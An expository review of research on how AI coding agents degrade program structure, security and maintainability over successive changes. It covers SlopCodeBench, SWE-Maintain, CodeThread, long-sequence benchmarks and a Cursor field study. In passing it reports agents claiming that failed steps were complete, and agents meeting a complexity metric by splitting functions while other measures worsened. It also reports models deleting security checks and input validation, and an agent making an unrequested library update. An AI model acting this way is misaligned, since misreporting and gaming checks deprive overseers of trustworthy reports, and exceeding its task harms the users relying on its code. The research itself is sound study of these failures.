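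Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both camps in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They objected that Perrow's pessimism rests largely on the weaknesses of redundancy, when engineers can also make a system safer by removing a hazard or simplifying the design so that fewer parts interact. They also doubted that the Berkeley findings would transfer to other systems. Air traffic control, for example, is safer partly because its designers loosened the coupling by keeping planes far apart. A carrier can stop flying in peacetime when conditions look bad, but Microsoft can't pause its email service to investigate a strange reading.

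Leveson and colleagues' argument fits the Microsoft outage best. Adding redundant gateway servers would have helped only to a limited extent, because every gateway server had the same defect. Separate pools, or a firm limit on how much extra traffic a server accepts when others fail, would change how the servers interact.

A limit that makes a server refuse work beyond its capacity also protects it against overload from combinations of conditions that nobody predicted, provided its operators know that capacity. The July fix had lowered that capacity on the newer machines, and tests on the older ones could not have shown by how much.

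## SlopCodeBench: coding agents extending their own programs

A coding agent may have to build on its own earlier code, so it inherits any damage it has done to the program's structure. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark revised in May 2026, measures this damage. The 5ESS study had to look for decay in the old records of thousands of programmers, whereas in SlopCodeBench a single agent writes the whole program and researchers can measure the program after every step.

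The benchmark has 36 problems, split into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent gets a new specification and extends its own program to meet it. The agent keeps its files but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its past decisions from the code. The specification defines the inputs the program must accept and the outputs it must produce, and leaves the internal structure to the agent. Hidden tests then check the program's external behaviour. The developers ran 15 models this way, asking each only for a program that fully met the specification.

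### A search tool in five checkpoints

One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool has to search Python files for exact text or a simple text pattern and print where each match starts and ends. A single short function can do this. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and rules that apply only to certain languages.

The third checkpoint is harder because the tool must match the structure of the code. A placeholder such as `$X` stands for any one element, and if it appears twice, it must match the same text both times. The pattern `$X == $X` would find code that compares something with itself. To do this reliably, the tool must identify where an expression begins and ends in each language. The last two checkpoints add selectors, which pick out code by its grammatical role, and automatic rewriting of matches, which may produce conflicting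 rewrites.

An agent that kept languages, rules and file handling separate from the start would have an obvious place for each addition. But it is quicker to add another case to the function that already works, as the programmer in the telephone example did for mobile phones. In one solution, the function `find_matches_in_file` had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint and contained nearly all of the program's decision logic.

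### The erosion formula and its threshold

SlopCodeBench puts a number on this concentration of decisions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. This equals the number of points where the code can go one of two ways, such as an `if` or a loop, plus one. Each function then gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Structural erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. It is narrower than architecture erosion because it does not take the intended structure into account.

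Suppose a program has two functions that each have 16 lines and a complexity of 5, and a third that has 36 lines and a complexity of 10. Their masses are 20, 20 and 60. None has a complexity above the threshold, so erosion is 0. If the agent adds one branch to the third function without making it longer, its complexity becomes 11 and its mass 66. Erosion rises to 66/106, or 0.62.

The program is hardly any worse than before, so a large change in one small program's score may mean very little. The agent can also easily undo the jump by moving five of the third function's ten branches into a new function. Both functions then have a complexity of 6 and erosion returns to 0, although every branch is still there.

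The benchmark's other measure, verbosity, is the share of code that is redundant, for instance because the agent copied a block instead of reusing it.

### Results for 15 models

GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196). No model fully solved any of the 36 problems. The standard is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints also count, so one early mistake can cause every later checkpoint to fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints without those regression tests and 66.8% on the core tests alone.

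Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. Some of this increase was unavoidable because the programs gained features. But erosion is measured as a share, so it would have stayed level if the agents had spread the new decisions evenly. The rise in the most complex function's complexity also shows that the trend doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

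Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge shows how this happens. Its `main` function reads the user's command and decides what to run. At the first checkpoint, `main` had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used a standard library to parse options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, such as one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. One small helper function could have handled all seven options. By the benchmark's formula, the mass of `main` grew about eighteenfold.

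### Comparison with 473 human repositories

The developers took the same measurements on 473 maintained Python repositories, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks, and sampled up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 (median) |
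| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 (median) |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The growth rates are hard to compare because the steps differ. An agent's step is a checkpoint, which can add a major feature to a small, new program. For a repository, a step is the gap between two sampled commits, and the program may be so large that months of work change only a small part of it. The sample also includes only repositories that somebody still thinks worth maintaining. A fairer test would give human programmers the same 36 problems and the same instruction to meet the specification and do nothing else.

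The difference in levels is more convincing, since only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. Popular projects were no less eroded than obscure ones (0.37 for the most popular group and 0.33 for the hobby projects), so the agents fell short of ordinary projects as well as the best-known ones. But a high score isn't always a sign of neglect. Hugging Face's `transformers`, a popular library of AI models, scored 0.451 for verbosity, slightly more verbose than the average agent program, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. This duplication lets a programmer change one model without breaking the others.

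### Does erosion predict later trouble?

A high erosion score matters mainly if it makes later work harder, and SlopCodeBench provides only weak evidence that it does. The correlation between a program's erosion and the agent's success at the next checkpoint was −0.018, which is practically zero, and the correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167. A plain line count correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. The developers also tried thresholds of 8 and 12 and other ways of weighting a function's length, and found much the same pattern.

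These correlations can't show whether poor structure hurts the next agent, because harder problems may produce both tangled code and expensive checkpoints. The programs were also small enough for an agent to reread in full, however badly organised they were. A better test would give agents the same task in differently structured code.

### Prompts that lower the level, and feedback that stops the growth

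The simplest remedy is to ask for better code, so the benchmark's developers tried two other prompts on three models. An "anti-slop" prompt listed bad habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and very large functions. A "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards.

| Model | Erosion: standard prompt | Erosion: anti-slop | Erosion: plan-first | Solved: standard prompt | Solved: anti-slop | Solved: plan-first |
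|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

Both prompts produced cleaner programs from the start, but the programs then mostly got worse about as fast as without the prompts, except for GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved from start to finish. The lower starting level still matters, because GPT-5.5's reduction of 0.28 equals more than ten checkpoints of erosion at the average growth rate for all agents, and no problem has more than eight checkpoints. However, GPT-5.5 solved only 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, down from 29, and the two prompts raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12% on average.

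Instructions given at the start of a checkpoint may have less effect as the work goes on. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, tried giving feedback after every edit instead. They ran four newer models on 35 of the problems: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. One group of runs had no feedback. In a second group, each edit triggered a general reminder to keep the code readable and well tested. In a third, the reminder also listed every function the agent had just changed that had a complexity above 6, and asked the agent to reduce that complexity.

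Without feedback, the newer models' programs ended with erosion of roughly 0.43 to 0.83, on a slightly adapted version of the measure. So the problem had persisted since May, though the four models did not include the strongest of late 2026. Dex Horthy of HumanLayer had argued much the same in September, citing SlopCodeBench data and a failed experiment at his company, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*.

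The reminder alone lowered erosion by 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model. With the list of complex functions, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. Measuring the code after each edit stopped nearly all of the growth, which the prompts did not do.

Part of this success comes from the threshold. Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion, counting every function used in only one place as part of the function that called it. For three of the models, only 8–18% of the improvement remained. The agents had mostly split large functions into smaller ones, which is what the feedback asked for. Splitting can make code easier to read and test, and in 17 of the 20 largest improvements the researchers inspected, the new pieces were sensible, named parts. The same three models also ended up with 14–21% fewer branches in total, so some of the simplification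 was real.

The simpler programs did not pass more hidden tests. The complexity list changed the share of tests passed by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +1.8. A different report, listing changed lines that the agent's own tests never ran, increased erosion for three of the four models, which suggests that an agent pushed to improve one measurement can let another get worse.

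In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found the same problem across research on improving AI-written code. Only 70 of the 628 studies reviewed measured any aspect of quality besides the one their technique was meant to improve. Many techniques also use several times as much computing as the single attempt they are compared with. Kadam therefore compared 66 of them with best-of-n, a simple alternative in which the model writes several versions and the one that scores best on an automatic check is kept. Fifty-one techniques appeared to beat a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-n on the quality it was designed to improve, and 22 did worse than best-of-n. Even if none of the 66 were better, we would expect one or two to look better by chance.

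In Kadam's tests, feeding an analysis tool's warnings back to the model beat best-of-n only on the number of warnings from that tool, and an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model. This is also a reason to be cautious about the near-zero erosion scores. But Kadam's comparison of the 66 techniques does not show how they would affect a program that an agent keeps extending, where preventing problems from building up could matter more.

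### Needle in the Repo: correct code in the wrong place

A general measure such as erosion can miss damage that depends on a particular program's design. For *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 21 small C++ projects, each with a design that a good change should respect. One already has code that reads and validates search filters, and the task is to let users type a filter such as `status=open` on a single line. A careful programmer would convert the line into the existing format and pass it to that code. The shortcut is to write a second validator, which works today but will give different results from the first as soon as somebody changes only one of them. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and a separate structural check looks for signs of the shortcut.

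None of the 23 combinations of model and setup solved that project. On average they solved 36.2% of the projects, and the best two solved 12 of 21. They solved 53.5% of the projects that needed one change, but only 20.6% of those that needed several changes in a row. They did worst at avoiding unnecessary dependencies between modules, succeeding in two of 46 attempts.

Zhu and colleagues report that 64 of the 483 results (13.3%) passed all the functional tests and failed only the structural check. Their table of results for each project adds up to 32 (6.6%), and they don't explain the difference. Either way, good tests would have caught most of the failures.

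Some of the structural checks are also debatable. One task asks for an `add` function that works for four types of number. Many models wrote four one-line versions, which failed the check because it required a single general one. Supporting a fifth type would take only one more line, so this design would add very little work later. The checks also search for particular pieces of text, so they could reject a sound design that nobody anticipated. Agents could read the projects but not run any code, which probably held them back.

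### Security over repeated rounds of refinement

Programmers also ask AI systems to improve code that already works. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, took ten short C and Java programs in which experts and scanning tools had found no vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, revise each one ten times in a row, with no human review in between. After the first round there were 2.1 vulnerabilities per program on average, and over the last three rounds there were 6.2. The number of critical ones rose by 37.6% after five rounds. (That increase must be relative to an early round, since the original programs had none.)

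Asking for new features produced 158 vulnerabilities, and even asking for better security produced 38. When told to make one program faster, GPT-4o first removed the checks that stop the program from writing past the end of its memory, and later added a custom memory system that could use memory after releasing it. Programs that became more complex also tended to gain more vulnerabilities, though longer programs have more room for both.

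*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 24 programs in Python and Java. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, a scanner found more vulnerabilities than at the start in 43.7% of the 96 series of revisions. The rate was 52.8% for requests to add features and 28.6% for requests to improve security. Three other models had rates between 4.2% and 10.5%, but those figures count only serious vulnerabilities, so they don't show that the other models were safer.

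To prevent security from declining, Chen and colleagues scanned GPT-5-Nano's code after every round and rejected any revision that added a vulnerability. The scanner then detected no decline, but an AI reviewer that looked for problems scanners miss found that security had worsened in 20.8% of the series, compared with 12.5% without scanning. In one example, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted the function that checked users' input. The scanner did not flag the change because the remaining code matched none of its patterns for dangerous code.

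The example shows how a change can pass the check and still remove a protection, but it is less clear that scanning made matters worse. If each method covered 96 series, as the percentages suggest, the difference is 20 series against 12, which could well be chance. The researchers suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes, but the total amount of code changed was almost the same with and without the scan. Adding ordinary tests to the scan also brought the rate back to 12.5%, while tests without a scan gave 22.9%, and their explanation does not predict this pattern.

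Before each round in their own remedy, an agent lists the functions and checks that the program's security depends on, and the system rejects any revision that removes an important one. Together with tests, scanning and feedback on rejected attempts, this cut the hidden decline to 2.1% of the series. However, the model completed only 77% of the requested revisions, compared with all of them without these safeguards.

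Newer models write more secure code. Kadam found that security improved with capability across thirteen current models. But on SusVibes, a set of tasks from real repositories, frontier agents still produced working but insecure code in about four out of ten cases.

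## SWE-Maintain and CodeThread: what later changes inherit from earlier ones

SlopCodeBench left open whether badly structured code makes an agent's next task harder. Two projects from 2026, CodeThread in June and SWE-Maintain in October, came closer to an answer by giving agents the same task twice, once in agent-written code and once in human-written code. In both, the agents' success rate was about five percentage points lower when they built on agent-written code. Their results conflict, however, on whether agent-written code that passes its tests still makes later work harder.

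### SWE-Maintain: one task, two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* introduced SWE-Maintain, a benchmark built from the histories of 50 Python projects. Most are small, with a median of 1,744 lines. Each of the 100 episodes consists of three changes the projects' developers made, in their original order. For each change, the researchers prepared a short instruction and a set of hidden tests. They also replayed the developers' changes and confirmed that all the tests so far passed at each step, except for a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during an agent's run, the cause is the agent's code rather than a conflict in the project's history.

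An agent attempts the second and third tasks of each episode in two settings. In one it starts from the developers' code for the preceding tasks, and in the other from its own code, including any mistakes. The instruction, model and tests are the same in both settings, and each attempt begins in a fresh session with no memory of the agent's earlier work. The researchers ran five coding systems with each of two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This produced 1,996 pairs of attempts rather than 2,000, because one combination lacked two episodes.

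Agents' success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss appeared in all ten combinations of system and model, and grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both settings start from identical code, the success rate was 1.8 points higher in the own-code setting, so chance is unlikely to explain the later losses. When both attempts succeeded, they used about the same amount of computing.

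The loss rose to 14.0 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass. Part of this larger loss comes from counting the same failure more than once. If an agent gets the first task wrong and never repairs it, the second and third tasks fail the stricter standard however well the agent does them.

### Failures that were already there

The researchers then split the pairs by whether the agent's own code passed every earlier test before the new task began.

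| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Everything passes, from developers' code | Everything passes, from agent's code | Difference in points | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and the new task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

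In 68% of pairs, the agent started from code that already failed at least one test of earlier work. Only 1.9% of those attempts ended with every test passing. These pairs also account for most of the loss on new tasks, with about 103 tasks lost over 1,349 pairs (7.6 points), compared with about 9 over the other 647 (1.4 points).

In one episode from `python_unidiff`, a library that reads lists of changes to text files, an agent had to add a function that reads such a list from a string. The developer's version wrapped the string so that the library could read it like an open file. The agent instead split the string into lines, which removed the line-ending characters, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings too. The agent passed when it started from the developer's code and used the wrapper, but failed again when it started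 from its own code and reused the faulty line-splitting.

Inherited test failures often occurred because agents had never finished the earlier task, not because they broke something that used to work. On average, agents solved 43% of the first tasks, so in the other 57% of cases they began the second task with the first unsolved. In 28% of the pairs with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. A human reviewer might have sent much of this work back.

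Some of the failures may also be unfair to the agents. In 26% of these pairs, the tests failed because names were missing or functions took different inputs, which can happen when a test depends on the developer's exact choices. But the agents' solve rate on new tasks was still 4.4 points lower when the researchers counted only cases where the inherited code ran and gave wrong answers.

The agents could not see the hidden tests, so they had no direct way to learn that their earlier work had failed. In a real project, the tests for earlier work would normally be in the repository, where an agent could run them. The 1.9% is therefore poor evidence of how well agents repair failures they know about. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* provides better evidence because its agents received reports of the requirements they had failed. Across 12 models, only 15.4% of failed stages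 recovered within two corrective revisions.

### A repair to one function and a repair to the whole module

Agents that started from their own sound code did about as well as those that started from the developers' code. In 53 of these 619 pairs, the agent succeeded only when it started from the agent's code, and in 36 only when it started from the developers'. The difference was 2.7 percentage points in favour of the agents' code, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

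The earlier example of a repair that passed two rounds of tests and then broke an unrelated task comes from `parse_crontab`, a library that works out when a scheduled job should next run. The agent's first task was to make the library work under Python 3. Python 3 had dropped some names from Python 2, including `xrange`, which programs used to count through a series of numbers. The developer added a few lines at the top of the module that defined `xrange` again and collected the accepted types of number under the name `_number_types`, so any function in the module could use both names. The agent edited only `next()`, which the tests ran, and replaced the old names there.

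Later code in the project used `xrange` and `_number_types` elsewhere in the module. The third task was to accept `-sun` as the end of a range of weekdays, and the agent managed this in the developer's version. In its own version, the two names were undefined, so most of the tests stopped with an error in code unrelated to weekdays.

The developer's repair was better because it covered the whole module. But the comparison also favours the developer, because the people who wrote the later code worked from the developer's version and could rely on its names. If they had worked from the agent's version, they would probably have written code that fit it, or noticed the error as soon as they ran their code.

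### CodeThread: the same function by a human and by an agent

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built CodeThread from existing benchmarks in which an agent has to fix a bug or add a feature in a real project. For each task, they emptied the functions that the fix or feature would affect, leaving only each function's name and inputs. An agent then rewrote the missing code from a description. They kept the rewrite only if it passed all the existing tests and did not already solve the original task. Finally, an agent attempted that task twice, once in the human's code and once in the rewrite.

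The three conditions differ in who wrote the original code and who built on it. In "human, human", people wrote both the original code and the solution, which the benchmark already supplies. In "human, agent", an agent builds on the human code, and in "agent, agent", it builds on an agent's rewrite of that code. Comparing the last two conditions measures the effect of who wrote the earlier code. No condition has humans building on agents' code, but trials with human maintainers examine that case.

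Patel and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks when they built on a rewrite. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks that often involve several files. Some of the other differences are based on very few tasks. On FeatBench, for example, only 16 tasks were available for all four models, so one task changes a model's score by more than 6 points.

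Combined, the full results contain about 2,560 pairs. Attempts built on human code succeeded 1,362 times and attempts built on agent code 1,231 times, a drop of about 5 percentage points. The two attempts had different outcomes in 454 pairs, and the one built on human code succeeded in 64.3% of these, a split too uneven to plausibly be chance. On average, agents lost the most on refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does (8.2 points), and the least on bug fixes (4.1 points).

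To look for causes, Patel and colleagues analysed 405 of the pairs with different outcomes. When the agent's rewrite had changed how a function checked its inputs or handled errors, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). The odds were also higher when the agent's second change added more lines to the rewrite than to the human code. None of the four measures of the rewrite's size and structure, including cyclomatic complexity, predicted the outcome.

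One example is the C function `clusterManagerMoveSlot`. The human version returned zero if a step failed, which signalled the failure to the rest of the program. If the error message contained certain words, the agent's version printed the error and carried on. The existing tests still passed. The agent left this behaviour in place during the next task, and a test for that task failed because of it.

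Such changes explain only part of the loss. Patel and colleagues used an AI judge to examine 262 cases where the rewrite behaved differently from the human code and only the human code led to success. The judge traced the failing test to the changed behaviour in 54 of them (20.6%). In 74.4%, it found that the failure had some other cause, which the researchers did not identify.

### How far the two results really conflict

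CodeThread found that earlier rewrites hindered later changes even though every rewrite had passed the existing tests, while SWE-Maintain found no such effect once the earlier tests passed. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | SWE-Maintain, sound starting code only | CodeThread |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the new task | −1.1 points (interval −3.8 to +1.6) | About −5 points |
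| Pairs | 619 | About 2,560 |
| Models | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 |
| Typical size of the human solution | 1 file, 17 lines (median for all tasks) | 3.3 files, 6.3 functions (average) |
| Pure refactoring tasks | Excluded | Included |
| Agent changes before the final task | One or two | One |
| Next task affects the agent's code | Sometimes | By design |

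SWE-Maintain found a gain of 2.7 points under the stricter standard, which requires all the earlier tests to still pass at the end. CodeThread's measure is closer to success on the new task alone. For success on the new task alone, SWE-Maintain found a loss of 1.1 points and could not rule out a loss of 3.8. The two SWE-Maintain results differ because agents that solved the new task broke earlier tests somewhat more often when they had started from the developers' code.

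SWE-Maintain and CodeThread also differ in how much later tasks involve agent-written code. In CodeThread, the next task always involves functions that the agent has just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, only 61% of later tasks changed a file that an earlier developer change in the same episode had also changed, and 55 of the 200 later tasks had no functional connection to the earlier ones. If agent code causes a 5-point loss when the next task has to change it and no loss otherwise, the average loss at 61% would be about 3 points, which is within SWE-Maintain's interval.

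The choice of models could account for much of the remaining difference. In CodeThread's full results, GPT-5 lost about 1 point overall, while GLM 4.7 lost about 9. The experiments share no models, and SWE-Maintain's are newer.

Test coverage probably also matters. The C function that hid its errors had passed every existing test, and the fault was discovered only when somebody asked for another change. SWE-Maintain's small projects and narrow tasks may make such faults less likely. But neither group measured how much of each program's behaviour its tests covered, so this explanation is a guess.

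CodeThread may also overstate the harm of inheriting an agent's code. It discarded any rewrite that had already solved the next task, although in a real project solving it early would be a benefit. Patel and colleagues say that the filter kept a large majority of tasks, but their full results for MiniMax M2.5 cover only 754 of the 1,377 they began with. Some of the missing rewrites may have failed the existing tests. SWE-Maintain also excluded tasks that the agent had already solved, but there were only 10.

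Both sets of results are compatible with a loss of two or three points from well-tested agent code. They conflict even less about the cause. The only specific fault in the agents' code that CodeThread tied to later failures was a change in behaviour that the tests had missed, not messy code. Messy code could still have caused some of the unexplained failures.

### What this means for structural measures

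Neither experiment found that complex code led to later failures. This counts against using a structural score, such as SlopCodeBench's erosion measure, to predict whether an agent will fail its next task. It also suggests, less strongly, that structure makes no difference.

SWE-Maintain had only 36 cases in which sound agent code led to a failure and the developers' code didn't, too few to detect anything but a strong pattern. CodeThread had more cases, but its analysis included four measures that tend to rise and fall together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. Its estimate for the rewrite's complexity was compatible with anything from roughly halving the odds of a failure to raising them by about 60%.

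In SWE-Maintain, among tasks that agents failed when starting from the developers' code, they were more likely to succeed when starting from their own code if it was simpler. This hints that structure matters, but it was one of 24 estimates, and we would expect about one to stand out by chance. Agents more consistently did better when their earlier change had already touched the functions that the next task needed.

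SWE-Maintain advises teams to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing, rather than by reviewing agents' code for style or structural drift. Running the tests is sound advice, but three-step episodes are not enough evidence for giving up the review. In the `parse_crontab` episode, the tests passed twice, though a reviewer might have asked why the repair covered only one function.

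### Longer sequences

Two or three steps are also too few to show how failures build up over months of work. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 stretches of history from 68 Python repositories, each covering 233 days and 71 commits on average. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent examined the tests that the program did not yet pass and wrote up to five requirements, and a second agent changed the code to meet them. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half.

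The prompts forbade both agents from running tests. An outside system ran them between rounds, so the agents could learn about a regression only after causing it. The result therefore measures how well a model can foresee the effects of an edit, and agents with normal tools would presumably break less. Chen and colleagues also found that all 20 models usually scored below human developers on a maintainability index, although the models' changes were shorter. They did not test whether a low score led to later regressions.

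*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML as *EvoClaw*, made a comparison more like SWE-Maintain's. It divided the recent history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related commits. Agents worked through a project's milestones in one continuous copy of the code, and also attempted each milestone separately, starting from the project's official code. Scores were above 80% on separate milestones, but in continuous work the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6, and no model fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones.

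The score combines the share of required new tests that pass with the share of changed test results that are improvements. Suppose a milestone requires 17 new tests to pass, and an agent gets 12 of them to pass but breaks 12 old ones. It has done 71% of the new work, but only half of the test results it changed are improvements, so it scores about 60%. Milestones had more than 6,000 tests of existing behaviour on average, so an agent could lower its score this much by breaking only 0.2% of them.

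Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate as the work went on, but their record of preserving existing behaviour stopped improving. Deng and colleagues traced individual failures in the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that old failures made up a growing share of the failures at later milestones. So part of the fall, as with SWE-Maintain's 14.0 points, probably comes from counting the same failure more than once.

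Continuous work can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) built SWE-STEP, a benchmark of 963 pull requests from six Python projects. They tested the strongest models on 80 of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 53 when it started each one from the developers' code, but only 35 when it carried forward its own code and the earlier conversation. GPT-5.2's total fell from 45 to 39.

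An AI judge attributed 20 of Claude's 45 failures to the agent returning to an earlier request. In one case, the agent saw old test results for a different feature and rebuilt that feature instead of fixing the assigned bug. The total drop was only 18 pull requests, so this confusion could account for all of it, even if the inherited code did no harm. SWE-Maintain avoids the problem by starting each task in a fresh session.

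SWE-STEP also recorded cases where the structure got worse but the work continued. Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven pull requests in the Haystack project, while an automatic estimate of technical debt rose sharply towards the end. The sequences were too short to show whether that debt would have caused trouble later.

The newest models still struggle with long sequences. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps each. A step, such as updating an interpreter to support the next version of the programming language Lua, could take hours. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of individual steps and completing every step in 18.5% of its attempts. If its successes were independent, it would complete an eight-step task only about 1% of the time, so its failures must be heavily concentrated in certain attempts.

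Across all the models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Hard tasks may explain part of this gap, as with the similar pattern in *FeatureArc*. Most steps also re-tested earlier behaviour, so an old failure could make the next step fail automatically. Running the later steps from correct code would have separated these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this.

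The agents often did not notice when something was wrong. When an agent reported that a step was complete and mentioned no problems, the step had failed 57% of the time, though only 26% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got the result "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It accepted this because the code from the previous step did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

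In successful runs, agents more often checked the program against something other than their own expectations. In one task, GPT-6 Astra updated the Guice library without being asked. The update changed how the application handled two web requests, and the step failed. In a successful run, an agent made the same update, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed the update.

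## Projects and companies that adopted AI coding tools

The benchmarks leave out most of what people do in a real project, such as choosing tasks, rejecting bad changes and tidying up afterwards. Field studies include this work, but they can't give the same task to two identical projects. One of the most detailed, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), examined open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor whose AI assistant can edit many files and run commands.

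### Cursor in 806 open-source projects

Programmers can store standing instructions for Cursor in a project's repository. He et al. searched GitHub for these files and treated the date of the first one as the date of adoption. They kept 806 projects that at least ten GitHub users had bookmarked. Most had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and half had three contributors or fewer.

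The study used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in projects that adopted Cursor with the change in similar projects that did not. Comparing adopters only with their own past would mix Cursor's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in those months. Suppose an adopter goes from 10,000 new lines a month to 15,000, while similar projects go from 10,000 to 12,000. The adopter's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the similar projects' output by 1.2, so the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2, or a 25% increase. This estimate is correct only if the adopter's output would have grown by the same factor as the others' without Cursor.

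To choose the comparison projects, the researchers estimated how likely each GitHub project was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and past activity, with most detail on the previous six months. They matched each adopter with three projects that had a similar estimated likelihood and used the same programming language but never adopted Cursor, which gave 1,380 comparison projects. The match was imperfect, since adopters had received an average of 1,076 pull requests before adoption, compared with 266 for the comparison projects. Difference-in-differences allows for different starting levels if the trends are similar, and the researchers found no significant difference in trends before adoption.

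In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. The gain disappeared after two months, and the average increase over the whole period was 28.6%. The researchers also scanned the code with SonarQube, which looks for likely faults without running the program. It gave 30.3% more warnings than expected, and a score for how hard the code is to follow was 41.6% higher than expected. Both increases lasted after the gain in lines of code had disappeared.

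### Three methods and two answers

An appendix repeats the analysis with two other ways of calculating the effect. The main method uses projects that never adopted Cursor, or had not yet adopted it, to predict what each adopter would have done without it. One alternative is an older method that fits one model to all the data, and can give wrong estimates because it compares later adopters with earlier ones. The other estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and averages the results.

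| Measure | Main method | Older method | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | +17.8% | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (not significant) |

All three methods show that output rose, but the third shows no sign that quality fell. The researchers suggest that its monthly groups were too small to detect a real effect, and they advise caution about the quality results. Small groups are probably not the whole explanation, because the third method's standard errors give 95% intervals of about −30% to +14% for warnings and −23% to +20% for complexity, and neither includes the main estimate. The methods also differ in how they adjust for changes in a project after adoption, such as its growth, and the researchers say there is no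 consensus on the right way to do this.

Both quality measures are totals for the whole program, so they usually rise as the program grows. The main method adjusts for the number of lines. In a further model that also accounted for each project's recent history, the results showed no effect of Cursor on warnings and about 9% more complexity than in projects developing in a similar way. These results suggest that Cursor mainly helped teams accumulate the usual problems faster.

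The researchers used the same model to test whether a more complex program slows later work. Its coefficient implies that doubling complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by about 39%. (The paper gives 64.5%, which seems to be a mistake, because output falls to 1/1.645 of its former level, a drop of 39%.) A 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce output by about 22%, far too little to cancel the initial gain. The researchers suspect that many programmers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

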